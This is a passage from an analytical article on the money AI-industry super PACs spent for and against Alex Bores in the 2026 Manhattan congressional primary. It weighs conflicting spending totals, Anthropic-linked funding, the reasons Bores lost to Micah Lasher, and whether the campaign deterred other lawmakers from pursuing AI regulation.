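The network's treatment of candidates it supports could also help show whether the charge was a pretext. Think Big has spent money in support of 16 Democrats, and Wright mentions an online tracker of politicians who received Palantir-linked donations, so someone could compare the two lists. If Think Big supported Democrats who had kept those donations, that would suggest it doesn't mind the connection in its allies. This would be modest evidence, since a donation is a weaker tie than a job and super PACs don't look for reasons to attack their own candidates. A former Palantir employee who agreed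 with the network about AI would make a better comparison.

Think Big spent nothing against Lasher, Bores's rival and a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act. Bores's work at Palantir could explain why the network targeted only him, but so could his larger role in AI legislation. He was the bill's lead sponsor in the Assembly and was promising to pursue similar legislation in Congress, which gave an opponent of state AI laws much more reason to single him out.

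## The money, the result and the effect on other lawmakers

### Who spent what

Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores, by Transformer's count of FEC filings up to 1 December 2026. It started well before the groups that defended him. Think Big had already spent $1.1 million in February, when the Anthropic-backed network Public First put in its first $450,000 for Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By primary day, the pro-Bores groups had spent about twice as much as Think Big, or a little more.

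Most of that came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's affiliate for Democratic races. You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR story. ArcaMax reported that Dream NYC spent more than $1.7 million and got most of its backing from two people who work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. In the last week, Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC funded by unions and progressive groups, bought $250,000 of ads, according to Wimbish (2026), in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*.

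The published totals for Bores's side differ a lot, partly because they cover different groups:

- NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives roughly $13 million, for the Public First network alone.
- City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* gives around $18 million, using a Politico tally of the Anthropic-linked super PACs and Larsen's group.
- Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, a Fortune story, gives $19 million for the "pro-safety" super PACs together, but names only Public First Action.
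- Leading the Future claimed $21 million across five groups, in a statement that appeared in The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie's*.

The rest of the difference comes from the figures for Jobs and Democracy PAC. One count of its filings puts its spending for Bores at $13.1 million, while Transformer's December page lists $15.03 million. Adding the three smaller groups' spending brings the totals to about $18.4 million and $20.3 million.

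Transformer doesn't explain the extra $1.9 million, but double counting is a plausible guess. The spending log in Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* (2026) lists six payments by the PAC of exactly $294,142 between 15 and 17 June, and five of exactly $114,285 on 16 June. If each set is a single purchase reported several times, the overcount is about $1.9 million, which matches the gap. But a committee can also buy ads in equal installments, so the higher figure may be right.

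NPR's total of more than $23 million for groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic matches Think Big's spending plus the higher figure. Its broader total of more than $29 million also includes other AI and tech groups. Total outside spending passed $40 million, according to Gioino (2026) in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*. That is about the sum of NPR's broader total and the $10 million that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent for Lasher. Bores said on election night that his opponents had spent "over $10 million", well above what Think Big reported.

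The pro-Bores money also came late. By 10 June, Think Big had reported $6.46 million against him on the FEC's *Schedule E* (2026), the form for independent expenditures. Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported only $3.9 million for him on its own *Schedule E* (2026), filed that day. The PAC therefore spent at least two-thirds of its money in the last two weeks, when Manhattan Democrats had already been seeing Think Big's ads for months.

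### How much of it was Anthropic's

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates for AI safety rules and doesn't disclose its donors. Public First Action has three affiliated super PACs: Public First, which works with both parties, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.74 million by the end of September. Transformer lists $15.4 million of that as coming from Public First Action and $4.05 million from Public First.

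A spokesman for the PAC said that Anthropic had restricted its gift to educating the public about AI policy and that the gift was not for political purposes, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Anthropic has also said that the money could not pay for election ads. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who runs the network, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that it had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. That would have been enough, without Anthropic's money, to cover everything Public First Action passed to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

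The restriction matters less than it sounds, though, because a nonprofit that gets $20 million for public education can spend on elections other money it would have used for education. Public First Action doesn't name its donors, so nobody outside it can check where the $15.4 million came from.

The money from Anthropic's staff is much easier to trace. Anthropic employees gave about $3.15 million of the $3.41 million that Public First raised from April to June 2026, according to its FEC filing. That includes $1 million from the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios reported that Public First passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the same quarter. Anthropic employees also gave $186,000 directly to Bores's campaign, according to Transformer's count in early June.

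Leading the Future is therefore right that people at Anthropic paid for a good deal of the support for Bores. It overstated this by describing all five groups as the network of "Anthropic and its allies" and calling them "dark-money" super PACs. The "dark-money" label best fits Public First Action. Larsen is an Anthropic investor, but he spent under his own name, and the backers of Guardrails Alliance include the American Federation of Teachers and the Working Families Party.

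Bores's rivals in the primary took up the charge anyway. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told Bores in a debate that he was in the middle of "a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that the fight was "one ideology versus another". Schlossberg's description oversimplifies the split among donors, since OpenAI employees made 21 contributions to Bores, worth $57,500.

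Some of the support for Bores may have been less open. The Verge Today (2026) describes a Politico New York investigation that found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting pro-Bores content, and evidence suggesting they were connected to You Can Push Back. Larsen's group declined to comment.

### Why Bores lost

Lasher beat Bores 39% to 35%, with 98% of scanners reporting. Schlossberg got 11%, Nina Schwalbe 7% and George Conway 6%, according to City & State. The Information reported that Bores lost by 5,000 votes.

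The margin was so small that the Palantir ads could have changed the result by moving about 2,500 voters from Bores to Lasher. But Lasher had a lot of other help, and almost any of it could also have changed the result.

According to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)*, Nadler, who had held a House seat since the 1992 election, endorsed Lasher on 9 February. Lasher had once worked for Nadler. He had also worked for Governor Hochul and been an aide to Bloomberg, and both endorsed him. The $10 million from the Bloomberg-backed super PAC was more than Think Big spent, and it was probably better aimed at electing Lasher because it promoted him directly, while voters whom Think Big turned against Bores could choose any of seven other candidates.

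Lasher represents the Upper West Side in the Assembly and Bores the Upper East Side, so each started with a home base. City & State counted the West Side among the night's winners. The three candidates behind them took a combined 24% of the vote, six times the gap between first and second. No one knows how those voters would have split between Bores and Lasher.

The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode AI, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin argued that anger at the network's attacks then brought Bores close to winning. NPR also judged that the ads, mailers and texts from both sides seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field.

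I'd treat this as plausible but unproven.

An assemblyman running for Congress for the first time often starts in single digits in the polls, and Bores could have climbed through ordinary campaigning. By the end of the race, outside groups had also spent about $18 million or more on advertising to support him. Calvin's account depends on the backlash having caused Bores's rise, but the polling he cites can't separate its effect from other causes.

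No published poll or precinct analysis isolates the effect of the Palantir ads. The $8.16 million also paid for Think Big's ads on other subjects, so it doesn't measure spending on the Palantir ads alone. A useful poll would have asked the same voters about Bores before and after they saw the Palantir ad. Precinct results would be less helpful, because television and streaming ads reached the whole district and the split between the East Side and West Side would hide a small effect. Think Big could compare voters who got its mailers with similar voters who didn't, but it has released no such comparison.

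The result is also a poor test of what voters think about AI rules, because the top two candidates had both sponsored the RAISE Act. Before the vote, Carson told the Associated Press that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and that "we win either way".

### A message to other politicians

Bores and his allies argued that the network cared less about one House seat than about the race's effect on other politicians. His strategist Alyssa Cass said it wanted members of Congress to believe that "the cost of trying to regulate the AI oligarchs is complete political destruction". In an essay for The Nation a week before the primary, Bores similarly warned that other politicians would judge from the race whether anyone could put any check on AI.

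Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both camps were sending a message. Leading the Future was signaling that politicians who lead a push for AI regulation without the industry's input will become targets, he said, and Public First Action was signaling that it will support them. Jobs and Democracy PAC described its own role similarly, telling The New Republic that candidates who champion AI guardrails "shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech".

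This account explains the size of the spending better than the importance of the seat does. Molly White, the independent researcher behind Citation Needed, told NPR that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI regulation in the next couple of years.

However, the threat was narrower than Cass made it sound. Leading the Future supports the final RAISE Act, and CNBC reported that it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a more aggressive version. A lawmaker could reasonably have concluded that a bill like California's was politically safe but a stricter one was not. That would still be a serious deterrent for people who want stricter laws.

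### Did it work?

Lasher was the first politician to respond. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment, and he pledged to pursue AI regulation himself. He also supports a moratorium on building data centers. He does not seem afraid, but he had less to fear than most politicians because he had just won a safe seat without either camp's money.

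Illinois enacted a frontier AI law in July 2026, a few weeks after the primary. This is weak evidence that the campaign against Bores deterred nobody, because the bill was almost certainly well under way before he lost, and legislators rarely drop a bill at that stage. The law is slightly better evidence about the effect of the threat than about the effect of his defeat, because its supporters could have known since November 2025 that Leading the Future was targeting him. Bills first drafted after June would be a much better test.

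Two other politicians spoke up within days. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had criticized AI super PAC money, and the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He won his race for the state Senate and told Axios, "The chamber may change, but the issues and my focus won't." In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate, published a plan far stricter than the RAISE Act. Under his plan, a federal agency would evaluate models before release, and a majority of board seats at AI companies would be filled by election or public appointment. When The New Republic asked him about retaliation, he replied, "What's another hundred-million-dollar super PAC, I guess?"

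Both had reasons to sound defiant, since Fiefia had already made the fight part of his campaign and El-Sayed was running as a critic of big money in politics. The New Republic reported that some people feared politicians would become more reluctant to regulate AI, but it did not name any lawmaker who had.

We can't conclude much from the absence of such a lawmaker, because a legislator who drops a bill for fear of a super PAC has good reason to keep quiet or give another explanation, while one who carries on can get a headline for courage. Researchers could get around this by comparing the number and strictness of AI safety bills introduced in 2027 with those of earlier years, though rising public concern about AI would increase the number of bills over the same period.

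There are also signs that siding with the network could hurt politicians. Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections*, a campaign site, says that more than 50 grassroots organizations are asking politicians to pledge to refuse Leading the Future's money. The campaign wants to make the super PAC "toxic", so it is not a neutral judge of its own progress.

### What each side did next

Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate Bores's loss. Asked about it, Vlasto said only that the organization would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as a sign that the network knew it hadn't caused the defeat. The statement is weak evidence for that, because the network may have seen no advantage in gloating over a candidate who had spent months campaigning against it.

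By CNBC's count in July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet had theirs. All of Public First Action's candidates except Bores had also won. But Kovacevich noted that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway, so these records are weak evidence of what the money achieved. He doubted there would be another battle like the one in Manhattan.

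Bores told supporters on election night that he "didn't get in this race to make a point about AI", according to NOTUS. He has since made AI his main project. On 15 September he launched Who Decides, a nonprofit, with his former chief of staff Anna Myers. It had raised $10 million and aimed to raise another $20 million in 2027. Bores told Gioino that the nonprofit would not try to outspend Leading the Future. It plans to work in 11 battleground states through organizations that Democrats already trust, helping them agree on "a shared floor of an agenda" for AI.

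The group faces a problem that both super PAC networks ran into. Many voters want more AI regulation, but few choose a candidate based on the issue. In a survey of more than 6,000 people by the Democratic-aligned firm Blue Rose Research, which Rogelberg cites, AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other.

Bores said that seven major presidential candidates and 16 members of Congress, all Democrats, had contacted him since the primary. This is the best sign so far that his defeat didn't make other politicians avoid him, though it rests on his word and he gave no names. The members of Congress had all contacted him within the previous week, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over AI safety, so their interest probably owed more to Coxon's resignation than to the primary.
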